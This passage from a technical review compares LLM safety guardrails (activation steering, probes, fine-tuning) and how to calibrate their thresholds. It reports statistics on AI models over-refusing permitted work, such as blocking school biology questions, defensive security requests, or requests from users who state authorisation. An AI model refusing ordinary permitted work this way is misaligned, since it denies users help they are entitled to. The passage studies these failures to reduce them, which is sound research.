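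When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, it answered 90% of XSTest's safe prompts on Llama and 94% on Qwen, only two to four points below the unmodified models. But it solved none of 200 maths problems on any of three models. They traced the failure on Llama to the gate, which placed most maths prompts on the harmful side of the threshold. The gate on Llama fired when similarity fell below $\theta$, so a prompt may have triggered it just by being unlike the examples. A developer who tested only on hard negatives would have missed this failure on ordinary maths problems.

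The gate is also all or nothing. Once it opens, CAST steers the whole answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports tests of CAST for reducing toxic language. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the gate opened so rarely that toxicity fell little even at high steering strengths. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, CAST reduced both MMLU accuracy and fluency.

### Predicting whether the model will comply

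A gate that classifies only the prompt also intervenes on harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Han, Qian and colleagues designed *SafeSwitch* (2025) to avoid these unnecessary interventions. It uses two probes, small neural networks trained on the model's activations. One predicts whether the instruction is unsafe and the other whether the model will comply. If together they predict an unsafe response, the system replaces the model's output head, which converts activations into token probabilities, with a version fine-tuned on refusals that explain their reasons. SafeSwitch therefore combines probing with fine-tuning.

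*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeSwitch, CAST and its own method on Llama 3.1 8B. BeaverTails and JailbreakBench are sets of harmful requests. AlpacaEval compares the modified model's answers to everyday instructions with the unmodified model's, so a score of 50% means no change.

| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails refused | JailbreakBench refused | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K correct |
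|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.9% | 93% | 93.6% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| CAST | 83.2% | 100% | 87.6% | 37.8% | 0.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 88.8% | 100% | 78.8% | 48.0% | 73.8% |
| ALTSTEER | 73.8% | 92% | 93.6% | 50.0% | 74.3% |

CAST failed at maths here too. SafeSwitch preserved maths performance and refused 14 more of every 100 harmful BeaverTails requests, but it also refused 15 more of every 100 safe XSTest questions. The result was worse on Qwen2.5 7B, where it refused 9 more harmful requests and 22 more safe ones per 100. These figures give equal weight to harmful requests and hard negatives. In real traffic, both are rarer than ordinary requests, which SafeSwitch seems to leave mostly unaffected.

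### Steering towards a safe alternative

ALTSTEER refuses no more harmful requests than the unmodified model because its purpose is to make refusals more useful. Its gate averages the similarity between the prompt's last activation and the refusal direction over all $L$ layers:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos\big(h^{(\ell)}, r^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The gate turns steering on when $s$ is above zero, which indicates that the model is already inclined to refuse. This may explain why the number of refusals hardly changes.

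Averaging across layers makes the gate more reliable. When Kwon and colleagues used only the layer they steered, the gate fired on nearly every test prompt for Qwen. With all layers, it caught 77% of harmful prompts on Llama and 81% on Qwen, and 96% of the prompts it flagged on Llama and 99% on Qwen were harmful. About 39% of the test prompts were harmful, so these figures imply false positive rates of roughly 2% and 0.6%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the gate would intervene on about 280 benign requests for each harmful one on Llama, and about 70 on Qwen.

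A second vector changes what the model writes after it refuses. Kwon and colleagues had the model answer the same harmful prompts under two sets of instructions, one asking for a bare refusal and the other for a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative. The difference between the average activations gives a vector $a$, from which they remove the part that points along the refusal direction:

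$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

As the answer proceeds, the refusal vector fades and the alternative vector strengthens. At token $i$ of a maximum $T$, the two strengths are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

On Llama, the two strengths start at 1.5 and 1.0, with $T = 512$. They are 0.75 and 1.5 by token 128, and reach 0 and 2 at the end of a full-length answer.

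Across four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's responses that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. The share of those alternatives that contained unsafe content also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. Out of every 100 harmful requests, about 61 got a safe alternative, up from 22, and about 13 got an unsafe one, up from 2. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, and ALTSTEER slightly lowered the share that got a safe one, from 84.3% to 83.1%. A mistaken intervention probably harms the user less when the reply still contains something useful, though Kwon and colleagues did not measure this.

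### A one-sided gate for images

Harmful images are difficult to collect for training models that accept both images and text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone would work on images. It did, but almost any image moved the activations towards refusal, whatever it showed.

Their method, MARS, first removes this shared effect. It feeds the model randomly coloured images, averages the activations to get $\mu$, and subtracts that average from each new activation to get $h_c = h - \mu$. The gate then keeps only the part of $h_c$ that points towards refusal. With $d$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

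$$s = \max(0,\; h_c \cdot d)\; d$$

An activation that points away from refusal gives $s = 0$, so the model answers as usual.

MARS rescales $s$ to length $\rho$, the distance from $h_c$ to the average refused prompt or the average accepted prompt, whichever is nearer. The size of $h_c \cdot d$ then cancels, and the update is $h' = h + \rho d$ whenever the gate is open. A harmless image that barely opens the gate therefore gets a full-sized push, much as it would with CAST. MARS intervenes at one layer and only for the first token of the answer, since that token largely determines the rest.

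D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images, and tested them on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures. The table shows results with and without MARS.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
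| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Qwen3.5 refused the fewest safe images but answered a quarter fewer exam questions correctly. D'Incà and colleagues describe this drop as modest over-refusal. As with CAST, the over-refusal and ability tests gave conflicting results.

Subtracting $\mu$ provides most of the protection for benign requests. Without that step, Molmo2 refused 99% of safe images. Removing the one-sided gate hardly changed how many images the models refused, and it lowered scores on a harder version of the exam by at most two points.

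### Steering without a gate

AlphaSteer has no gate. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$, so the push depends on the activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$$

The matrix $P$ projects out every direction in which benign training activations vary, leaving what is called the null space of the benign data. Sheng and colleagues then fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ by regression so that harmful training activations get a push close to the refusal vector $r$. A benign activation like those in training is projected to zero, so it gets no push.

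Suppose each activation had only two numbers and all benign training prompts lay along the first axis, at points such as $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. The projection $P$ erases the first number and keeps the second. If a typical harmful prompt is at $(1, 1)$, the regression finds the matrix that maps its projection, $(0, 1)$, to $r$. Steering therefore adds $\lambda b r$ to any activation $(a, b)$.

| Request | Activation | Push |
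|---|---|---|
| Benign, like the training data | $(1, 0)$ | none |
| Harmful | $(1, 1)$ | $\lambda r$ |
| Benign, of a new kind | $(1, 0.2)$ | $0.2\,\lambda r$ |

The new benign request gets a fifth of the push meant for a harmful one. Whether that causes a refusal depends on how close the model already was to refusing it. A harmful request at $(3, 0)$ would get no push, so the model could also wrongly answer a harmful request.

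Sheng and colleagues measure how well the benign training data covers a new benign prompt. Their measure is the share of the activation's squared length that lies in the benign directions. For the request at $(1, 0.2)$ this is $1/1.04$, or 96%. On Llama they report coverage of 96% to 99%, depending on the layer. So a benign prompt with high coverage can still be pushed noticeably, although in a real model the uncovered part may point in directions where the matrix has little or no effect.

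Steered models need enough benign training data to keep answering safe questions. The steered Llama answered 91% of XSTest's safe questions when trained with about 14,000 benign prompts, but 58% with 3,000. It refused equally many jailbreaks in both cases. The benign prompts don't need to include every subject, however. When Sheng and colleagues removed all maths prompts, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84% and Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%.

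Benign activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the developer has to choose how little variation to treat as zero. Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions with the least benign variation as available for steering. When they raised this share to 99%, Llama refused nearly all jailbreaks, but it answered only 78% of XSTest's safe questions and its GSM8K score fell to 33%. When they lowered it to 10%, Llama was as helpful as the unmodified model and refused 82% of jailbreaks. The share works much like a classifier's threshold, even though AlphaSteer never explicitly classifies a request.

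At the 60% setting, AlphaSteer refused 93% to 98% of jailbreaks on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, it refused three, four and seven more than the unmodified models did, and its maths scores stayed within three points of theirs. Replacing the linear regression with a small neural network kept refusals high but reduced the share of safe questions answered from 91% to 64%, perhaps because the network overfitted.

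### Checking the first answer before intervening

All the methods above act before anyone has seen what the model would have written. RISA lets the model finish an answer first and then compares that answer with a score for the prompt. Fixed rules score the clear cases. For the rest, a probe reads the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. RISA has three possible actions:

- If the model answered and the score is high, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal.
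- If the model refused and the score is low, RISA asks the model to try again with added guidance.
- Otherwise, or if the prompt is too unlike the training data, the first answer stands.

RISA can therefore correct harmful answers and, less reliably, over-refusal. Replacing a harmful answer with a standard refusal always works, but a second attempt at answering a wrongly refused request may produce another refusal. If RISA picks the right action with probability $q$ and the new answer is acceptable with probability $\rho$, it fixes only a share $\rho q$ of wrongful refusals.

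Chang and colleagues tested it on three models, with 200 prompts per benchmark, of which 100 were the safe part of XSTest.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful requests refused | 68% → 90% | 67% → 98% | 77% → 95% |
| HarmBench: unsafe answers | 20% → 7% | 29% → 2% | 6% → 1% |
| Do-Not-Answer: harmful requests refused | 63% → 86% | 50% → 94% | 55% → 92% |
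| Do-Not-Answer: unsafe answers | 0% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| XSTest: safe requests refused | 12% → 15% | 4% → 14% | 7% → 13% |
| OR-Bench: benign requests refused | 26% → 24% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 46% |

RISA is less protective than its refusal figures suggest. On Do-Not-Answer, it added 23 to 44 refusals per 100 requests, but the models had given almost no unsafe answers without it, and most of their responses had neither refused nor helped. On HarmBench, RISA did prevent harm. For Llama, it reduced unsafe answers by 27 per 100 harmful requests and added 10 refusals per 100 safe ones.

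Over-refusal rose on XSTest for all three models and fell on OR-Bench for two. Of the six changes, only the increase on XSTest for Llama and the decrease on OR-Bench for Qwen3 were statistically significant. RISA rarely intervened on ordinary questions. It changed none of 1,319 maths answers on any model. It wrongly refused 47 of 3,153 science and mathematics exam questions for Qwen2.5, five for Llama and two for Qwen3. However, the user has to wait for the complete first answer, so an operator can't display the text as the model writes it.

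### Abstaining when the model doesn't know

A model can also abstain, which means declining because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The same methods could in principle trigger abstention. A probe would estimate how likely an answer is to be unsupported, and if the score was high, steering would make the model say "I don't know". A false positive would withhold a correct answer from the user.

Steering a model toward knowledge-based refusal may also cause safety-based refusal, and vice versa. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a near-identical partner for each that it should answer. In a set about finding phone numbers, for example, the first prompt might name a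 person who doesn't exist and the second a real private individual. Son and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the partners' activations from those of the prompts the model should refuse.

The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were similar, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their partners also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged clearly only in the last layers, where the model's likely next words shifted towards uncertainty for knowledge refusals and towards law and privacy for safety refusals.

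Son and colleagues then added each direction to prompts that the models had been answering. Refusals generally increased on both kinds of prompt, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. A safety guardrail that steers along a general refusal direction could therefore also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. Adding only the part specific to one kind changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Son and colleagues suggest that selective control would need to target that later stage, but they did not test this as a guardrail. They also kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so they cannot tell how often steering would withhold correct answers in borderline cases.

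At the same error rates, a probe used for abstention produces far fewer false positives per correct detection than one used to block harm, because wrong answers are much more common than dangerous requests. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and a probe catches 60% of the wrong answers while withholding 5% of the right ones. It stops 120 errors and withholds 40 correct answers, or one correct answer for every three errors. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a safety guardrail with the same rates would refuse more than 800 benign requests for each harmful one it caught. A probe too inaccurate for blocking misuse could therefore still be useful for abstention.

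Fine-tuning can also teach both knowledge refusals and safety refusals, but the order matters. When Son and colleagues trained models on knowledge refusals first, the models kept their general ability. Training on safety refusals first substantially reduced both general ability and the number of correct answers.

### Fine-tuning on the same benchmarks

Fine-tuning for refusal usually means training a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a variant that trains the model to move its activations on harmful text away from their usual values, which disrupts the harmful answer, while keeping its activations on benign text close to their original values.

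Sheng and colleagues compared steering with both kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak column shows the mean score across the seven attacks. For the unmodified model and AlphaSteer, this mean is about a point higher than the average printed in the paper.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH correct | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
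| Refusal fine-tuning | 69% | 90.0% | 31.4% | 27% | 79% |
| Circuit breakers | 84% | 84.8% | 23.7% | 18% | 48% |
| AlphaSteer | 93% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |

On XSTest, AlphaSteer and refusal fine-tuning differ by only three prompts. Fine-tuning reduced the quality of everyday answers and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, much more than AlphaSteer did. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced AlphaSteer, which used a simple fine-tuning recipe with the same amount of data as AlphaSteer. A developer who tuned the recipe and added more benign examples might see smaller drops.

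Nguyen and colleagues show how much the fine-tuning method matters. They trained base models, which have had no training in following instructions, in three ways, keeping the data as similar as they could. One version learned from example answers, a second from examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering, and a third from pairs of better and worse answers, using a method called ORPO. Each cell gives the share of harmful jailbreak prompts that succeeded, followed by the share of safe XSTest prompts refused.

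| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Example answers | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Better and worse answers (ORPO) | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Training on plain example answers made Llama refuse an additional 54 of every 100 safe prompts, while jailbreak success fell by only eight points. ORPO led to less over-refusal and fewer successful jailbreaks than this training on all three models. Training on examples with reasoning cut jailbreak success on Gemma by 20 points with almost no over-refusal, but the model then has to write out its reasoning before each answer, which takes more compute. These results show that fine-tuning does not always cause heavy over-refusal, but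 they cannot be compared with the figures for AlphaSteer, which started from finished chat models and faced different attacks.

Steering can also be combined with fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues steered the Gemma model trained with ORPO away from refusal. The share of safe XSTest prompts it refused fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while successful jailbreaks increased only marginally.

### The cost of changing or undoing each method

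An operator can undo steering by setting $\lambda$ to zero, which restores the original model for the next request. Adjusting the trade-off is nearly as quick because it requires changing a strength or threshold instead of retraining the model. Sheng and colleagues report that, for Llama 3.1 8B, computing AlphaSteer's matrices took 90 seconds and refusal fine-tuning took 20 minutes. The gap would matter more for a larger model, but they did not test one. In either case, testing the new setting on benign requests is likely to take longer than making the change.

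Undoing fine-tuning means going back to an earlier copy of the weights. This is simple if the safety training was the last step, but difficult if other training followed, because the operator would lose that training too. Circuit breakers are easier to reverse when the developer stores the changes to the weights as a separate add-on.

Steering vectors fit only one model, and the false positive rates that Shire and Kim measured after model updates suggest that gates would need recalibration whenever the weights change. The operator also needs software that can alter activations while serving many users at once, whereas a fine-tuned model runs on any standard system.

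Finally, the operator can log every request that opens a gate and later check a sample for false positives, which fine-tuning doesn't allow. AlphaSteer has no gate, but the operator could log the size of the steering instead, since Sheng and colleagues found that it was much larger for harmful prompts than for benign ones. Users have no such record, and if the steering is hidden, as in the safeguard that Anthropic withdrew, they may not know there is anything to report.

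## Setting the threshold and pricing a false alarm

Lowering the threshold makes a guardrail catch more harmful requests but also flag more benign ones. Operators usually either set a limit on false alarms and catch as much harm as that limit allows, or assign a weight to each kind of error and minimise the weighted total.

### A budget for false alarms

Let $D(\tau)$ and $F(\tau)$ be the detection rate and the false positive rate at threshold $\tau$, and let $\alpha$ be the budget. The operator solves

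$$\max_\tau D(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\tau) \le \alpha$$

Raising the threshold can never increase detection, so the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the false-positive budget. To find it, the operator scores a sample of benign requests and sorts the scores. With 10,000 requests and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

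Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Nobody has verified that every WildChat conversation is harmless, so 0.1% is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate. Three systems with thresholds set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, so the WildChat figure was an overestimate in these cases. One of the three was a cascade, whose first stage could only lower the rate.

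Setting a threshold from a false-positive budget requires no harmful examples. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, fits thresholds on clean data only, without regard to how many attacks they catch. It also applies the budget to the final decision rather than to each detector. If seven detectors had each flagged 10% of clean cases, together they would have sent 47% to review, close to the 52% expected if their errors were independent.

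Some classifiers can't meet a strict limit on false positives because their scores are too coarse. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), language models that scored inputs directly used only 10 or 11 different values. If 2% of benign requests get the top score, any threshold flags either none of the benign requests or at least 2% of them. Probe scores vary almost continuously, so probes rarely have this problem.

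### The price of a miss

Any false-alarm budget implies a judgement about how bad a missed attack is. Suppose again that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the operator can choose between two thresholds.

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Share of harmful requests missed | 30% | 10% |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 5,000 |
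| Harmful requests missed | 30 | 10 |

Point B adds about 4,500 false alarms and prevents 20 misses. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 225 false alarms. In general, with $p$ as the share of requests that are harmful, $M$ as the false negative rate and $c$ as the cost of one error, B is better when

$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}}} > \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{F_B - F_A}{M_A - M_B}$$

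The break-even number of false alarms per miss depends heavily on $p$, which operators can only estimate. It would be 2,250 with 10 harmful requests in the million and about 22 with 1,000.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the guardrail does when it fires. If a user loses ten minutes to each wrongful refusal, the extra false alarms at point B waste 750 hours, or 37.5 hours for each miss prevented. If the guardrail instead falls back to a weaker model and the user loses one minute, the loss is under four hours for each miss prevented.

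The expected harm from a miss is harder to estimate. One answered request rarely leads to an attack, because the person may give up, fail or already have the information. The expected harm is therefore the probability that the answer enables an attack that would not otherwise have succeeded, multiplied by the damage. For a biological weapon, the damage could be so large that even a tiny probability outweighs the harm of thousands of mistaken refusals.

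Anthropic made a similar argument when it released Fable 5, although its classifiers may not read activations. Because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic, it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. The classifier also covered a "safety margin" of content that was very likely benign. Anthropic compared this with withholding the whole model for weeks or months, which would have left users in every field without it.

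Some rules for choosing a threshold implicitly set how many false alarms count as much as one miss. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. A one-point rise in the miss rate therefore counts the same as a one-point rise in the false positive rate. In the example, one percentage point is about 10,000 benign requests but only one harmful request, so one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. The paper also considers setting the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which misses none of those examples but puts no limit on false alarms.

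Several developers of steering methods used the F1 score to set their gates, but F1 depends on the proportion of harmful examples in the test data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because misuse is much rarer in real use than in a benchmark built to study it. On a benchmark that is half harmful, point B has a higher F1 than point A (0.94 against 0.82), but in the traffic of the example it has a lower one (0.03 against 0.21).

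### Google DeepMind's error weights

Kramár and colleagues stated their weights openly. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, E_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The paper explains that harmful requests are very rare (it calls them "true negatives", apparently a slip) and that the guardrail should almost never flag an ordinary prompt. It considers occasional false alarms on hard negatives acceptable.

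Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, they penalise misses more heavily than they appear to. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses make one miss count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. In the example above, these weights would favour point B.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which at the same base rate makes one miss count as much as 200 false alarms and would favour point A. They changed the weight because the probes missed too many attacks. They also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, but found the results confusing because scores jumped when a probe crossed a limit. Their appendix gives results for both weightings. The table shows the rolling-means design they selected for closer study.

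| | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long benign prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

With 100 short attacks among 1,000,000 requests, the higher miss weight would add about 4,900 false alarms and prevent eight misses, or roughly 600 false alarms per miss prevented. That is above the limit of 200 implied by the first weighting but below the limit of 1,000 implied by the second. The two columns may describe different probes rather than one probe at two thresholds, because the weights also affected which of the 100 random seeds the researchers kept.

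The weight on hard negatives seems to have had no effect on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues list hard negatives in their training and test data but not in the validation data, so this weight only affected how they scored finished probes. An operator who wants to limit false alarms for security staff would have to include hard negatives in the data used to set the threshold.

### How many benign requests a claim needs

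A guardrail with a true false positive rate of $F$ has a probability of $(1-F)^n$ of flagging none of $n$ independent benign requests. If it flags none, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $F$ once this probability is 5% or less, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

| Claimed limit on the false positive rate | Benign requests needed, with no false alarm |
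|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The requests must be independent. Six thousand messages from 60 people are much weaker evidence than one message each from 6,000 people.

A small sample also forces the operator to set a stricter threshold, which lowers detection. Gao set thresholds to keep the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 372 benign requests, up to 11 could score above the threshold, but with only 69, none could, so the threshold had to equal the highest benign score. A test of browser agents had 23 independent benign cases, too few to show that any threshold would meet even a 10% limit. Gao's procedure then sets no threshold and the monitor never fires, but Gao doesn't count the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

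*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows how unreliable a threshold set on a small sample can be. Because thresholds set on chat may not suit robots, the paper recalibrates text classifiers on 71 benign robot instructions and allows each classifier to flag one. The measured false-positive rate is 1.4%, but the true rate could be as high as 6.5% at 95% confidence.

Small samples also make some of the Gemini false-positive rates uncertain. Kramár and colleagues tested 33,132 short benign prompts but only 812 long ones. Their ordinary attention probe flagged none of the long prompts, which supports a rate below 0.37% but is only weak evidence for a rate below 0.05%. The published percentages for hard negatives suggest a test set of about 149 prompts. If so, the selected probe's 6.7% represents ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 12%.

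Conformal calibration, which Bista and colleagues use, needs fewer examples but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the probability of a false alarm on a new benign request only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. Limiting this probability to 0.05% requires at least 1,999 benign examples.

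Both methods assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data. In Gao's test of agents exposed to hidden instructions, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. For the activation probe, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time.

### From one exchange to a whole session

False alarms add up over a user's session as they do over an agent's task. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 exchanges is $1 - 0.9995^{100}$, or about 4.9%, if the errors are independent. They often aren't, because someone whose work resembles misuse sends many similar requests. For example, a guardrail might flag half of all exchanges in one session out of 1,000 and none in the others. The average rate is still 0.05%, but only 0.1% of sessions have a false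 alarm, and those are nearly unusable.

An operator can avoid the independence assumption by calibrating on whole sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. The operator takes the highest score in each benign session and sets the threshold so that only the budgeted share of those scores crosses it. If 299 independent benign sessions produce no alarm, the operator can claim a rate below 1% per session, provided future sessions are similar in length and content. To support the same claim from single exchanges, the operator would need a rate of about 0.01% per exchange, nearly 30,000 benign exchanges to demonstrate it, and an assumption about how the errors combine.

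### Rates for particular groups

Suppose biologists send 1% of benign requests, and a guardrail flags 5% of theirs and 0.01% of everyone else's. The guardrail flags only about 0.06% of benign requests overall, but a biologist who sends 20 a day gets one false alarm a day on average. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues' probe and text classifiers all refused 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

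Studies of models' own refusals show how large the gaps can be. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts on average, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests.

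The average also depends on the mix of topics in the test. The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that, before Anthropic revised its biology classifier, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 36% of 120 academic questions. They blocked all 15 questions on school biology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The rates for individual subjects are rough because each had only 15 questions, but a test with more mathematics would have given a lower average.

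Calibrating a guardrail on one kind of difficult request can make it worse on another. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, set a probe's threshold using harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". At that threshold, the probe flagged a median of 59% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks across 15 models, while the models themselves refused a median of only 4%. Mishra and colleagues advise calibrating on difficult harmless requests, and their result suggests including several kinds.

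An operator can require that every group stays within the budget:

$$\max_k F_k(\tau) \le \alpha$$

Here $F_k$ is the false positive rate for group $k$. A limit of 0.05% then requires about 6,000 benign requests from each group, which may be hard to collect for a small profession. Gao had too little data to apply such a rule. One text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 2.67% overall and 14.29% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, but the higher figure came from only two false alarms.

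The operator can also set separate thresholds for different groups of users. Requests from verified biologists are probably harmful less often than requests from anonymous users about the same subjects. By the formula above, a lower $p$ raises the number of false alarms per prevented miss, which justifies a higher threshold for the biologists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this involves a different threshold or a different classifier.

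A user's claim to have a legitimate purpose is a poor basis for choosing the threshold, since an attacker can make the same claim. Such claims may not help honest users either. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised or taking part in the competition, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such statements. When the researchers removed the statements from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%.

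## Testing on data the guardrail has not seen

A false positive rate measured on test data holds only for traffic that resembles that data. Developers often make a test set by shuffling all their examples and setting aside a fifth. The probe never trains on those examples, but it trains on many others from the same sources, so it can do far better on the test than on live traffic.

### Why a random split flatters a probe

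Developers usually build a training set by combining published datasets, and many of these are entirely harmful or entirely benign. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, and the Enron collection only benign office emails. Any feature that identifies the dataset therefore also predicts the label, so a probe can end up classifying emails as benign and elaborate role-play as harmful. A random split won't expose this, because the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples.

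*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary questions. In eleven of the datasets, every prompt has the same label. Given the datasets' sizes and label proportions, a classifier could be right about 90% of the time without detecting harm, if it identified each prompt's dataset and gave that dataset's more common label. A simple classifier identified the dataset from raw activations with 89% accuracy.

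Fomin's remedy is to leave out one whole dataset at a time. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the developer trains $K$ probes and tests each on the dataset it never saw:

$$\text{result}_i = \text{metric}\big(f_{\text{trained on all except } D_i},\; D_i\big)$$

The same kind of linear probe gave very different results under the two tests.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, leaving out each dataset |
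|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For some benign users the difference is much larger than these averages suggest. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but that can't explain a twentyfold increase. A likely reason is that many of the emails left in the training data contained attacks. An operator who relied on the first test before using the probe in an email product would have expected one false alarm in 125 emails and got one in six. The other four benign datasets had false positive rates of 0.4% to 7.6% when Fomin left them out of the training data.

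Detection rates varied just as much. On one set of attacks against AI agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

The pooled AUROC may make the ranking look worse than it is, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes that need not share a scale. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely across left-out datasets. This is a problem in itself for operators, who have to choose a threshold before the new traffic arrives.

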